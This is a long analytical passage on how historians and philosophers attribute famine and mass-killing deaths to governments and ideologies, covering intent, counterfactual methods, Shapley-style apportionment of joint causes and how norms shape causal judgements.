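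Bias in who died is also weaker evidence of a plan to kill than it may seem. The Five-Year Plan of 1928 left Ukrainian areas with less grain than other areas with the same production targets, but nobody would have starved if the harvests had been as large as the plan assumed. Markevich and colleagues leave open whether the leaders intended a famine from the start or chose to let Ukrainians starve when the harvest failed, but they hold the regime culpable either way.

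The second possibility fits the evidence better. It explains why nobody has found an order to starve Ukraine, and why the government cut its quotas while still taking grain from starving villages. By the winter of 1932–33 the leadership was knowingly imposing lethal conditions, and imposing them more harshly on Ukrainians. That is a much graver charge than failing to send relief, and it doesn't require proving genocide.

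### The Great Leap Forward and Bengal

China's leaders collected grain through a system modelled on the Soviet one. Nancy Qian, one of the three economists behind the Ukrainian study, examined it in 2015 with Xin Meng and Pierre Yared. According to Markevich and colleagues, that work found that the Chinese regions that produced more food did not suffer less from the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared blamed this partly on a lack of trustworthy information. Peasants had reasons to hide grain, and local officials had reasons to overstate or understate harvests. Planners who heard of a shortage couldn't tell whether it was real, so they kept collecting until they could check.

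This account is close to what Rummel believed before 2005, and it places many of the deaths under reckless policy. The pattern of deaths also counts against deliberate targeting. The famine struck the Communist Party's own rural base, including the home provinces of its top leaders, and it did not single out an ethnic group as the Soviet famine did. But a lack of information excuses leaders only if they were trying to get it. If officials exaggerated harvests because they feared punishment, the people who punished them share responsibility for the false reports. Once the leaders knew that villagers were starving, any further grain collection belongs one level above reckless policy, whatever they had believed at first.

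The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, is harder to classify because writers disagree about its basic cause. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had enough rice, but that wartime inflation put it beyond the reach of rural labourers. The writer Madhusree Mukerjee puts much of the blame on Winston Churchill's war cabinet for refusing to provide enough ships to bring in grain. The historian Mark Tauger thinks crop disease had ruined the harvest, causing a real shortage.

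On Sen's account, the authorities at least failed to relieve people they could have fed from local supplies. If the government's war spending drove up prices and continued after people began to starve, that would be reckless policy. On Tauger's account, the government did not cause the shortage, but a refusal to send ships would be worse, because redistribution within Bengal could not have been enough. If Mukerjee is right about the cabinet, its conduct resembles Stalin's refusal to seek grain abroad and should be described the same way. The two cases still differ in other ways. British officials removed rice and boats from coastal districts in case Japan invaded, which was reckless because people depended on both. Stalin's government took grain by force across whole regions, exported some of it, and sent back people who tried to escape.

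### Does intent matter?

Many people find these distinctions distasteful. A villager who starves because of a grain quota is as dead as a prisoner shot by the police, and probably suffers for longer. Counting only intentional killings would leave out most of the people who died under Stalin and Mao. It would also make any government that kept itself ignorant look better, because leaders who never asked about the hunger could say they never intended the deaths.

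A count of the deaths a government's policies caused should include famine victims, whatever the leaders wanted. But people who ask how many deaths an ideology caused usually want to know what to blame it for, and for that they need to know what its followers were trying to do.

The Nazi Hunger Plan for the occupied Soviet Union, which de Waal calls the paradigmatic case of planned extermination by starvation, would have killed more people the better it worked. According to Davies and Wheatcroft, Stalin instead expected collectivisation to raise both harvests and living standards, and before 1931 would have dismissed any warning of mass hunger as counter-revolutionary propaganda. His beliefs made him unable to recognise a disaster until it was under way, which is a serious charge against them but a different one from wanting the deaths. The remedy also differs, because free discussion among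 its members might lead a movement that expected plenty to change course when it produces famine, but wouldn't help the victims of a movement that wants them dead.

Blame doesn't always require a death, either. The legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum points out, in the World Peace Foundation's *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation*, that prosecutors at the International Criminal Court can prove the crime of starvation without showing that anyone died of it. The law treats the conduct as wrong in itself and the number of deaths as a separate matter.

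A total can serve either purpose, as long as its author says which levels of responsibility it includes and applies them to every government. A writer who counts the whole Great Leap famine on the grounds that intent is irrelevant also has to count the deaths in Bengal that British policy caused or could have prevented. A writer who leaves out the deaths in Bengal on the grounds that Britain merely failed to send relief also has to leave out the Soviet deaths that imported grain would have prevented.

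## What would have happened otherwise

Stalin's refusal to import grain caused deaths only if imported grain would have saved lives. Any causal claim about a single event depends on a counterfactual of this sort. Researchers can test whether smoking causes cancer by comparing thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers. But there was only one Russia in 1917, so anyone who blames the revolution for later deaths has to compare the real country with an imagined one. James Fearon noted in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that political scientists routinely do the same when they test an explanation against a case in which the supposed cause is absent.

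The number of deaths an event caused is then the actual number of deaths minus the number there would have been without it, as with excess deaths. But a historian has to imagine a whole alternative course of events, called the comparator, rather than only assume a death rate as a demographer does.

### Weber's method

In a 1905 essay, the German sociologist Max Weber explained how historians could make such comparisons. He was replying to the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought it pointless to ask whether Prussia would have gone to war in 1866 if Bismarck had decided differently. Weber noticed that Meyer had answered a question of this kind elsewhere. Two shots had set off the street fighting in Berlin in March 1848, and Meyer called them unimportant because, without them, any other accident would have started it.

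In Weber's method, the historian imagines one factor missing or changed, then works out what would probably have followed, using the other known facts and general knowledge of how people behave. Weber called an alternative outcome "objectively possible" if the known facts could have produced it. A historian who says that Greece could have become a theocracy after a Persian victory at Marathon is relying on evidence, such as the influence of Greek oracles and the Persians' practice of ruling through local religions. This differs from saying that a train has possibly left the station, which only means that the speaker doesn't know.

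Weber called a cause "adequate" if it would have produced the result in the great majority of circumstances. If it did so only through an unusual combination of circumstances, he called it a chance cause. The off-centre weight in a loaded die is an adequate cause of the number it favours. The way someone shakes a fair die also determines the number, but no general rule connects the two. Weber thought historians could compare causes this way, though never with exact probabilities. On his account, calling Bolshevism an adequate cause of mass killing means that a Bolshevik government would have killed on a large scale in most situations it might have faced, including those without a world war or Stalin.

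Weber took much of this from the theorist Johannes von Kries. Gaaze (2019) argues that logical weaknesses in von Kries's theory can lead to illegitimate judgements in Weber's. One difficulty is that the answer depends on how the historian describes the cause. "Bolshevik rule" might not be an adequate cause of famine even if "Bolshevik rule under Stalin after a poor harvest" is.

### Lewis's nearest possible world

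In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis defined counterfactuals more exactly, using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "Without the revolution, the famine would not have happened" is true if there is no famine in the worlds without the revolution that are otherwise most like ours. To find such a world, Lewis kept history unchanged until just before the event, prevented the event by a small "miracle", and then had everything follow the ordinary laws of nature.

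The philosopher Julian Reiss, in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, shows that historians instead ask how the change could have come about. For example, Yuen Foong Khong asked whether Britain could have prevented the Second World War, or made it less terrible, by confronting Hitler in 1938. Neville Chamberlain was too committed to appeasement to change course, so Khong imagined Winston Churchill or another hawk as prime minister. But Churchill would probably also have rearmed Britain faster, so if the imagined outcome is better, it isn't clear whether firmer diplomacy or a stronger army caused the improvement.

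The same problem arises with 1917. If a miracle had made the Bolshevik seizure of power fail on the night, Lenin would still have been in Petrograd and might have tried again a week later. If Lenin had died months earlier, the party might never have tried, but his death would also have changed everything else he influenced.

Reiss also points out that something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose that if the Greeks had lost to the Persians at Salamis, they would have moved to Sicily and preserved their culture there. Their victory still saved Greek culture, even though the culture would have survived a defeat. Similarly, if another government would have shot as many Russians as the Bolsheviks did, the subtraction gives zero, but the Bolsheviks still killed the people they shot. The subtraction measures how much difference the revolution made. Reiss thinks this is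 usually what historians want when they judge a person's significance or a policy's effects, but it can't replace a judgement of guilt.

### Testing "no Bolshevik seizure of power"

In a book they edited in 1996, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed tests for separating serious historical counterfactuals from idle ones. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow adapted several and added others in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000). Their tests can be applied to the claim that far fewer people would have died if the Bolsheviks had not seized power.

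The tsar abdicated in March 1917, and a weak Provisional Government, led from July by Alexander Kerensky, continued the war against Germany. The Bolsheviks overthrew it in November.

The claim "Without communism, millions would have lived" is too vague to assess, because it leaves open what changes, when, and which deaths count. A clearer version is "If Lenin had died in early 1917, the Bolsheviks would not have tried to seize power that year, and fewer people would have died from political violence and famine in the former Russian Empire by 1953."

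The parts of the story also have to be compatible. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that America would have grown almost as fast without railways, because someone would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways. In the Russian case, a writer can't assume both that the generals stopped the Bolsheviks by overthrowing Kerensky and that Kerensky's government founded a stable democracy.

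Tetlock and Belkin also wanted a counterfactual to change as little of the historical record as possible. Lenin's death is a small change, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* that it would have prevented the Bolshevik coup. He thinks Lenin's followers would not have acted without him, and says that in decades of studying the period he has not heard of another party that seriously considered such a coup. A democratic Russia is a much larger change. Lebow uses it as an example of a "miracle" counterfactual, because the researcher would probably have to alter the country's economy, class structure and ideology too. So evidence that Lenin's death would have prevented the coup doesn't show that Russia would have become a democracy.

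Consistency with established theory is harder to check because, according to Lebow, historians and political scientists have few generally accepted theories. Statistical patterns offer some help. Most of the new democracies in central and eastern Europe after the First World War had become dictatorships by the late 1930s. Russia was poorer than several of them and had less experience of elections, so a researcher who assumes it would have stayed democratic needs a reason to treat it as an exception.

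Finally, a good counterfactual should lead to predictions that new evidence could contradict. If Caplan is right, the unpublished papers of other Russian parties should contain no serious plans for a coup. *Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes tournaments in which experts would make predictions about the past, and these could be used to score such judgements.

### Tsar, republic or generals

A claim that passes these tests still needs an alternative to compare against. The three most obvious alternatives to Bolshevik rule lead to different answers, because each would also have caused deaths.

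| Comparator | Change required | Civil war | Famine from forced collectivisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued tsarism | The monarchy survives March 1917 | Possible, since the war with Germany and the unrest continue | Very unlikely |
| Liberal republic | The Provisional Government survives and keeps control of the army and the peasants | Smaller, or none | Very unlikely |
| Military dictatorship | Generals take power, perhaps after General Kornilov sends troops towards Petrograd in September 1917 | Likely, against socialists and national minorities | Very unlikely |

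Robert Conquest put the civil war deaths at 9 million, and how many of them a writer can blame on the Bolsheviks depends heavily on the alternative they are compared with. A writer can blame them for nearly all of these deaths if the alternative is a peaceful republic, but for far fewer if it is a military dictatorship, since the generals would probably have fought the socialists too and might have used force to take back land that peasants had seized. Continued tsarism is the least useful comparison for November 1917 because the monarchy had already fallen, though it fits the separate question of what the whole revolution caused.

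The choice of comparator matters much less for the famine of 1932–33. Russia had suffered famines under the tsars, and tsarist officials had set compulsory grain quotas in late 1916, so hunger would have been possible under any of these governments. But none of them was likely to force more than a hundred million peasants into collective farms. Bolshevik rule therefore made a famine on that scale far more likely than it would have been under any of the three.

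The Second World War is a much bigger complication. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in it, more than Stéphane Courtois attributes to Soviet communism. Hitler exploited fear of communism to gain power, so without a Bolshevik Russia there might have been no Nazi Germany and no invasion. Or Germany might have invaded a weaker Russia and killed even more people. The estimated toll of the revolution could double or fall to zero depending on which of these a writer assumes.

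People can also choose a point of comparison because it gives the answer they want. Lebow notes that the Allied victory in the First World War looked good from London and Washington because it prevented German domination of Europe. For Polish Jews it was a disaster, since a German victory would almost certainly have meant no Hitler and no Holocaust. Comparing India with China raises the same problem for capitalism.

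### How experts judge near-misses

Historians and political scientists know the evidence best, but their judgements of what nearly happened are not very stable. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba and withdrew them after an American blockade. The experts judged when a peaceful ending had become inevitable, and also when every more violent ending had become impossible. These are logically the same moment, but the experts systematically judged the outcome to have been more open when they considered the violent alternatives.

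In another experiment, experts judged how inevitable the crisis had been. One group received no prompts, a second received three points at which the crisis might have gone differently, and a third received those points with three arguments for why each was plausible. The more detail the experts received, the less inevitable they judged the crisis to be.

This doesn't show which group was right. People who know how something ended tend to forget how uncertain it once seemed, so the extra detail may have corrected a bias, but detail can also introduce bias. In an earlier study by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues, people who read imagined accounts of patients' lives after therapy rated those outcomes as more likely, even when they knew the accounts were hypothetical.

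In a survey of international relations specialists, those most attached to general theories, such as nuclear deterrence, were the most dismissive of plausible alternatives to what had happened. They were also the most likely to argue that later events would have returned history to its original course. Lebow gives no figure for the strength of this pattern.

Politics had a similar influence. Tetlock found that conservative specialists on the Soviet Union were less willing than liberal ones to believe that communism would have been milder if the party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. Lebow reports that specialists on the Soviet Union commonly used counterfactuals that suited their existing views during the Cold War. A survey of historians about 1917 would therefore partly measure their politics. Agreement between a conservative and a socialist historian is better evidence than agreement between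 two who share the same politics.

### Are such questions worth asking?

In *Altered Pasts*, the historian Richard Evans argues against most counterfactual history. He thinks people who write it often have little evidence, choose their starting points carelessly and confuse different levels of causation, and that many of their accounts of long-term consequences are wishful thinking. The historian E. H. Carr called such speculation a parlour game. But Carr also claimed that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which, as Lebow points out, implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

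The historian Niall Ferguson defends counterfactuals because people in the past faced an open future, as everyone does now. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution shortly before the 2024 American election, he said there were "at least two futures before us". To prevent idle speculation, he would allow only alternatives that people considered and wrote down at the time. Under this rule, a historian could ask what would have happened if the Bolshevik leadership had followed Kamenev and Zinoviev, who argued against the uprising in October 1917, but not what would have happened if Lenin had died of an unexpected illness.

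Lebow, who also defends counterfactuals, thinks this rule is much too strict because accidents and impulsive decisions also change history. He adds that Ferguson himself breaks it. For example, Ferguson suggests that a larger German army might have prevented the First World War, but the German chancellor never seriously considered the expansion plan this depends on.

Evans's criticism is strongest against another of Ferguson's claims, that continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914. That would have required Germany to defeat both France and Russia, treat its neighbours well and become peaceful and liberal, and Lebow finds no argument connecting these steps. The criticism is much weaker against the claim that more Ukrainian peasants would have survived if officials had taken less grain from them in 1932. Anyone who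 rejects all counterfactuals would have to stop attributing deaths to any government, because even saying that an executioner caused a prisoner's death implies that the prisoner would otherwise have lived longer.

### Distance between cause and outcome

Long chains are weaker because every step has to hold. If each step has probability *p*, given that the earlier steps have happened, a chain of *n* steps has probability *pⁿ*. At 50 percent per step, a chain of five steps has a 3 percent chance and a chain of eight has about 0.4 percent. Even at 90 percent per step, the chances are only 59 percent and 43 percent. Lebow illustrates the problem with the deliberately far-fetched claim that there would have been no world wars and no Holocaust if Mozart had lived to 65, because he would have developed a new style that held back romanticism, which would have weakened nationalism and changed German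 politics.

A low probability means that one particular alternative is unlikely, not that history would have turned out the same anyway. The claim that the twentieth century would have been different without Marx is almost certainly true, because many different histories would make it true. The claim that 94 million fewer people would have been killed requires a much more specific history.

Counterfactuals about the deaths from collectivisation become less certain the earlier the imagined change. According to *The Collectivization Counterfactual* (The Counterfactual History Review, 2014), Stephen Kotkin argues that the Soviet Union would have avoided collectivisation if Stalin had died of illness in 1921 or been assassinated in 1928. The 1928 version is stronger because collectivisation began soon afterwards and historians know who Stalin's rivals were and what they wanted. Imagining Russia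 without Lenin from 1917 requires assumptions about fifteen years of politics before the famine. Caplan is confident that Lenin's death would have prevented the civil war, but accepts that some other catastrophe might have struck Russia within a few decades.

Imagining a world without Marx requires assumptions about more than eighty years of European history, and no small change would remove his ideas. If Marx had died young, other socialists would still have attacked private property, and Russia would still have had violent revolutionaries. The group that assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881 was not Marxist. A different doctrine might have justified a similar dictatorship, or no such dictatorship might have come to power. Marx's absence would also have changed the democratic socialist parties of western Europe, so the imagined world would differ from ours in far more than its death toll.

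The same is true of claims about capitalism and colonialism. Historians can estimate how many people in Bengal would have survived if the British cabinet had sent more grain ships in 1943, because they know roughly how much grain a ship carried and how many people it could feed. To estimate how many Indians would have survived without any British rule, they would have to choose among several possible histories of India spanning nearly two centuries. For capitalism as a whole, they would also have to decide how people would have produced food and medicine without it, and how many people would have been born.

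## Dividing responsibility among joint causes

Even if historians knew how many people would have survived a famine under every alternative, such as better rain or the government taking less grain, they still might not be able to say what share of the deaths was due to the government. Most disasters have joint causes, which together produce a harm that none would have produced in full alone, and there may be no single correct way to divide that harm among them.

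### An invented famine

Take an invented country where two things can go wrong in the same year, a drought and a seizure of grain by the state.

| | No seizure | Seizure |
|---|---|---|
| **No drought** | 0 deaths | 200,000 deaths |
| **Drought** | 100,000 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |

Most villagers can survive a dry year by eating stored grain, and most can survive the seizure of that grain if the harvest is good. If the grain is seized in a dry year, they have neither stored grain nor a good harvest, and a million people die.

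Without the drought, 200,000 people would have died instead of 1 million, and without the seizure of grain, 100,000 would have died. A cause's attributable fraction is the share of the harm that would not have occurred without that cause. Here it is 80 percent for the drought and 90 percent for the seizure, which adds up to 170 percent.

The arithmetic is correct. Acting separately, the two causes would have killed 300,000 people in total, so the other 700,000 deaths required both causes. Preventing either cause would have prevented those 700,000 deaths, so each cause's fraction includes them.

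Subtracting these fractions from 100 percent is as wrong as adding them together. The seizure accounts for 90 percent of the deaths and the drought for 80, but someone who hears only the first figure will naturally assume that the drought accounts for the other 10 percent. The same caution applies to the estimate that unbiased grain collection would have cut the predicted famine deaths in Ukraine by 92 percent. Some other change, such as abandoning collective farms, might have prevented most of the same deaths.

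The same pattern appears in real data. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known set of figures on lung cancer. The risk was 0.12 percent for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95 percent for smokers, 0.67 percent for asbestos workers and 4.51 percent for people who did both. If the figures reflect cause and effect, about 85 percent of the cancers in the last group would not have occurred without smoking, and about 79 percent would not have occurred without asbestos.

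### Rules for splitting the total

People who want shares that add up to 100 percent need a rule for dividing the 700,000 deaths that required both causes. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and takes the average number of deaths that each one adds:

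> drought = ½ × (100,000 − 0) + ½ × (1,000,000 − 200,000) = 450,000
>
> seizure = ½ × (200,000 − 0) + ½ × (1,000,000 − 100,000) = 550,000

The orders are imaginary and do not depend on which cause came first in the country. With two causes, each gets the deaths it would have caused alone plus half of the 700,000.

An equal split sounds fair, but it is an assumption. Other rules use the same four numbers and also add up to a million:

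| Rule | Drought | Seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drought as given and count what the seizure added | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Take the seizure as given and count what the drought added | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Shapley value | 450,000 | 550,000 |
| Divide in proportion to what each would have done alone | 333,333 | 666,667 |

Critics of the government would probably prefer the first rule, and its defenders the second. Mathematicians can prove that only one rule meets a given list of conditions. *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, for example, defends a method drawn from game theory as the only one that satisfies three "reasonable" principles. But such a proof only shows what follows if people accept the principles, and nobody could establish by inspecting the villages that the drought's true share was 450,000.

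The Shapley value also depends on how finely someone divides the causes. Suppose the seizure requires both an order from the capital and local officials willing to carry it out, and neither has any effect without the other. The Shapley value now gives each of the three causes 333,333 deaths. The drought's share has fallen by nearly 117,000, although the same people died in the same way. A historian who lists five government decisions and one drought may therefore blame the government more than one who treats those decisions as a single policy.

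Luo and colleagues use real figures to show how much the choice of rule can matter. One of their rules, which matches the Shapley value when there are two causes, assigns 52 percent of the responsibility to smoking, 46 percent to asbestos and the rest to background risk. A rule that treats negligent employers as more blameworthy than smokers gives asbestos 56 to 57 percent, while one that treats smokers as more blameworthy gives smoking 61 to 62 percent. Which cause gets the largest share therefore depends on the rule, even though the cancer rates stay the same. Luo and colleagues don't try to settle how people should choose between the rules.

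Courts sometimes have to choose among joint causes because somebody has to pay compensation. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), a case that Luo and colleagues discuss, workplace asbestos had raised a person's risk of a fatal cancer by only about 18 percent over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The UK Supreme Court still held the employer fully responsible, because the exposure had "materially increased the risk". That may be a good rule for compensation, but it would be a strange way to count deaths, since most people with that level of exposure who developed the disease would have developed it anyway.

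Presenting a Shapley value as a death toll is misleading, even though the method is a defensible way to split a bill. Readers will take "the seizure killed 550,000 people" to mean that 550,000 people would have lived without the seizure, when in fact 900,000 would have.

### Measuring causes without dividing the deaths

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the separate causes of an individual event.

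Scientists often try to avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation between cases each cause explains. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, and that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. If the invented drought had struck every district and only some had suffered seizures, the seizures would explain all the differences between districts. If every district had suffered seizures and only some had been dry, the drought would explain all the differences, even though nothing had changed in how drought and seizure kill people.

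The philosopher Robert Northcott notes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) that Lewontin's point about single cases is widely accepted, at least for genes and environment. But in *Weighted Explanations in History* (2008), he argues that historians can still measure how strong a cause was by the difference it made, holding background conditions constant.

Northcott's example is the rise of Nazism, with made-up probabilities. Suppose mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread antisemitism together gave a Nazi government an 80 percent chance of coming to power. Without unemployment the chance would have been 10 percent, without Hitler's charisma 20 percent, and without antisemitism 30 percent. Subtracting each of these from 80 percent gives the three causes strengths of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The strengths add up to 1.8, more than the total probability of 0.8. Northcott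 sees nothing wrong with that, because several causes can each be responsible for most of the same effect.

A common objection is that the result depends on which cause the historian removes first. For example, once the historian has removed unemployment, removing antisemitism makes little further difference. Northcott replies that a cause has a different strength in each set of circumstances. The invented drought has a strength of 800,000 in a country where the state seizes grain and 100,000 in one where it doesn't, and both numbers are correct.

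This is compatible with Lewontin's argument, which rules out shares of a total. Historians can compare Northcott's strengths, which aren't shares, as long as they don't add them up. Northcott considers the strengths objective once someone has chosen the cause, the effect and the comparator.

Northcott argues that deep causes, such as an economic system, don't have to matter more than individual decisions, as some writers assume. He adapts an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober and two colleagues, in which a government has 30 possible policies. The threat that capitalists will stop investing rules out the 5 radical ones, and a minister picks one of the other 25. The threat explains why the government didn't adopt a radical policy, and the minister's choice explains why it adopted that particular moderate one. Neither cause is more important in general. Similarly, people can argue indefinitely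 about whether Stalin or the Soviet system caused a famine if one side is asking why the state took grain by force at all and the other is asking why it took so much in one particular winter.

### When either cause would have been enough

Causes can also overlap in the opposite way. Suppose two armies with opposing ideologies pass through the same district at the same time. Each takes half of the grain, and each would have taken all of it if the other had stayed away. The district's million people starve. They would still have starved if only one army had come, so the attributable fraction for each army is zero, and supporters of each ideology can truthfully say that the victims would have died anyway.

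If two armies cause a million deaths and either alone would have caused them all, philosophers call the deaths overdetermined. Under the simple counterfactual test, neither army is responsible, because the same number would have died without it. Removing both armies gives the right total, but it doesn't show how much responsibility each one bears.

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by allowing other facts to change first. They define a degree of responsibility:

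> degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, so no vote counts as a cause under the simple test. But if five of the voters had switched sides, the result would have depended on each of the six remaining votes. N is therefore 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, N would have been 0 and each person who voted for the winner would have had a degree of 1. In the district with two armies, N is 1 and each army has a degree of 1/2.

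A member of a committee that votes unanimously for a grain seizure therefore can't escape responsibility by saying that the others would have approved it anyway. But the degrees of responsibility add up to nearly 2 for the 11 voters and to 6 for the 6 voters, so they aren't shares of the outcome, and multiplying a death toll by them would make no sense. Chockler and Halpern also say that their definition leaves out intentions and the other options people had, so it doesn't measure moral guilt.

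Partial overlaps are probably more common than complete ones. If the invented drought alone had killed 700,000 people, the seizure alone 800,000 and both together a million, the attributable fractions would have been 20 percent for the drought and 30 percent for the seizure. The remaining half are the 500,000 people who would have died from either cause alone, so no third cause is needed to explain their deaths.

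### How people pick "the" cause

Most people choose one cause and treat the others as background, without calculating any of this. Investigators, for example, blame a fire on a spark and don't mention the oxygen. The philosopher David Lewis called the principles behind such choices "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them. According to Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found two such principles in the way lawyers, historians and everyone else talk. People prefer abnormal conditions to normal ones as causes, and they prefer voluntary human acts to almost anything else.

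Hart and Honoré give the example of a famine in a poor country. A local peasant blames the drought, because it rains enough in an ordinary year. An official of the World Food Authority blames the government for failing to store grain, because droughts are common there and governments ought to prepare for them. The two may agree about the rain, the harvest and how many people a reserve would have saved, but they disagree about what is normal. Dray points out that this disagreement is partly moral, since the official expects more of the government than the peasant does.

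Dray finds the same kind of disagreement over the causes of the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor thought Hitler's aggressive policies were normal for a country with Germany's potential power, so he attributed the war to the other powers' failure either to keep Germany weak or to help it regain its natural position. Hugh Trevor-Roper thought Hitler was far more aggressive than earlier German leaders and judged him by the standards of the years after 1918, while Taylor took his standard from several centuries of European wars. A writer can use Taylor's standard, but then has to excuse the conquests of every other great power as normal too.

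People prefer to treat voluntary acts as causes, so when they trace a cause back, they tend to stop at a free choice. Someone who thinks Stalin could easily have acted differently will stop at Stalin, while someone who thinks his beliefs or the situation he inherited left him little choice will go further back, perhaps to Lenin or Marx.

Experiments support Hart and Honoré. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes a study in which people read about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and none are left. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Each had taken one pen,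 and the problem would not have arisen if either had left their pen on the desk, but only the professor had broken a rule.

Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what people would most sensibly change next time. Later research has confirmed the pattern. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes that experiments support both of Hart and Honoré's principles. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, treat the preference for naming rule-breakers as causes as an established effect. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a formal definition of causation that takes normality into account.

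Researchers have started to test whether language models make the same choices. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, 2025) assembled 1,093 short stories with questions about causes, and took the correct answers from experiments on human judgement. Agreeing with most people is a reasonable goal for a story about a broken machine, but a poor one for a famine under Stalin or in British India, because people disagree about what those governments owed their subjects. A model that learned to match people's answers would also learn their view of what is normal, and would probably state it as a fact about causes.

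Two honest historians can therefore accept every number in the table for the invented famine and still name different causes. One says the seizure killed the villagers, because states shouldn't take food from people in a drought. The other says the drought did, because in that period every state took grain and the rains rarely failed so badly. A better estimate of the deaths won't settle their disagreement, but they can argue about those standards, and each can check whether the other applies the same standard elsewhere.

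### Why the totals can't be added

Several causes can each account for most of the same deaths, so one person can properly appear in the death tolls of two ideologies. For example, people have blamed the deaths of the Russian civil war on both communism and capitalism. The socialist total of 158 million for capitalism includes the Second World War, so it must include many of the 25 million deaths that Courtois attributes to Nazism. This overlap alone doesn't show that either side is wrong about the causes, though either may be.

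Nobody should add the totals for each ideology to find out how many people ideologies have killed, or use them in a pie chart of the twentieth century's dead, because the sum counts some victims two or three times. It can also leave people out if the totals rely on the simple counterfactual test, as with the villagers whom either army would have starved. A combined total has to start from the individual deaths, count each one once, and allow each to have more than one cause.

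A model asked about the invented famine could say that a million people died, that about 900,000 of them would have lived if the state had not seized the grain, and that about 800,000 would have lived if the rains had come. It should add that at least 700,000 people belong to both groups. If the user asks which cause was really to blame, the model can explain what each answer assumes about how a government should behave in a drought.

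## Whether an ideology can be a cause

Unlike a drought or a grain seizure, an ideology is not an event with a place and a date, and Karlsson and Schoenhals are right that it cannot commit a crime. But that does not rule it out as a cause of deaths. A rumour cannot commit a crime either, yet a rumour that a minority has poisoned the well can get people killed.

Ideas cause harm only through people, and there are three main routes:

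- **Motivation.** People kill because of a goal or belief that they took from the ideology.
- **Justification.** People who want to kill for some other reason, such as keeping power or taking a neighbour's land, use the ideology to convince themselves or others that it is right.
- **Institutions.** Followers of the ideology abolish the courts, newspapers and rival parties that could have stopped the killing.

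The Soviet famine of 1932–33 involved sincere belief, opportunism and a lack of political checks. Lev Kopelev, who searched Ukrainian villages for grain as a young activist, later wrote that he had sincerely believed in what he was doing. Someone who simply wanted a neighbour's house could denounce the neighbour as a kulak, the Communist Party's word for a rich peasant. Because the party had banned every independent newspaper and rival party, nobody could report the hunger in print or vote the government out.

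What would have happened without an ideology depends on how it contributed to the deaths. If it supplied the motive, the killing might never have started without it, but if it only supplied a justification, the killers might have found another one. An ideology can also cause harm through institutions, and that harm can continue long after most people have stopped believing in it.

### The case against communist ideology

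In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Red, the colour of stars and blood*, Stéphane Courtois argues that communist regimes made mass crime a system of government and that "not one" of them is an exception. He accuses only the communism that Lenin and his successors practised, not the idea of common ownership. He calls it absurd to hold doctrines from before Christ, the Renaissance or even the nineteenth century responsible for what happened in the twentieth. Anne Applebaum adds that every communist regime adopted Lenin's belief in a one-party state. Ethiopia's ruler Mengistu Haile Mariam had his own Red Terror in the 1970s, nearly sixty years after Lenin's.

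Other historians explain why the pattern might exist. Richard Pipes argued that people rarely give up their property willingly, so a government that wants to abolish property has to keep forcing them to. Rudolph Rummel blamed absolute power combined with an ideology that claimed to have all the answers. In his view, communists saw themselves as fighting a war on poverty and exploitation, and accepted deaths as people do in any war they think just.

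The social scientists Daniel Chirot and Clark McCauley describe a more specific mechanism. Communist leaders were certain that socialism could work, so when a plan failed they blamed saboteurs, spies and class enemies. This certainty helps to explain why leaders would persist with a farm policy that was destroying the harvest. Self-interest explains that poorly, because a cynical ruler would have had good reason to drop the policy.

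### Strategy, war and dictatorship

Benjamin Valentino thinks leaders' goals explain mass killing better than their societies' beliefs do. On his account, small groups of rulers choose mass killing to keep power or to carry out plans that they think enemies threaten. They can do this without an enthusiastic public, as long as people won't take risks to protect the victims. Other scholars emphasise circumstances. Eric Weitz points to the collapse of the rule of law in times of crisis, and Adam Jones to the Russian Civil War, which accustomed a generation of Bolsheviks to cruelty. Others blame Stalin's paranoia, or the power that Stalin and Mao had over both the police and appointments.

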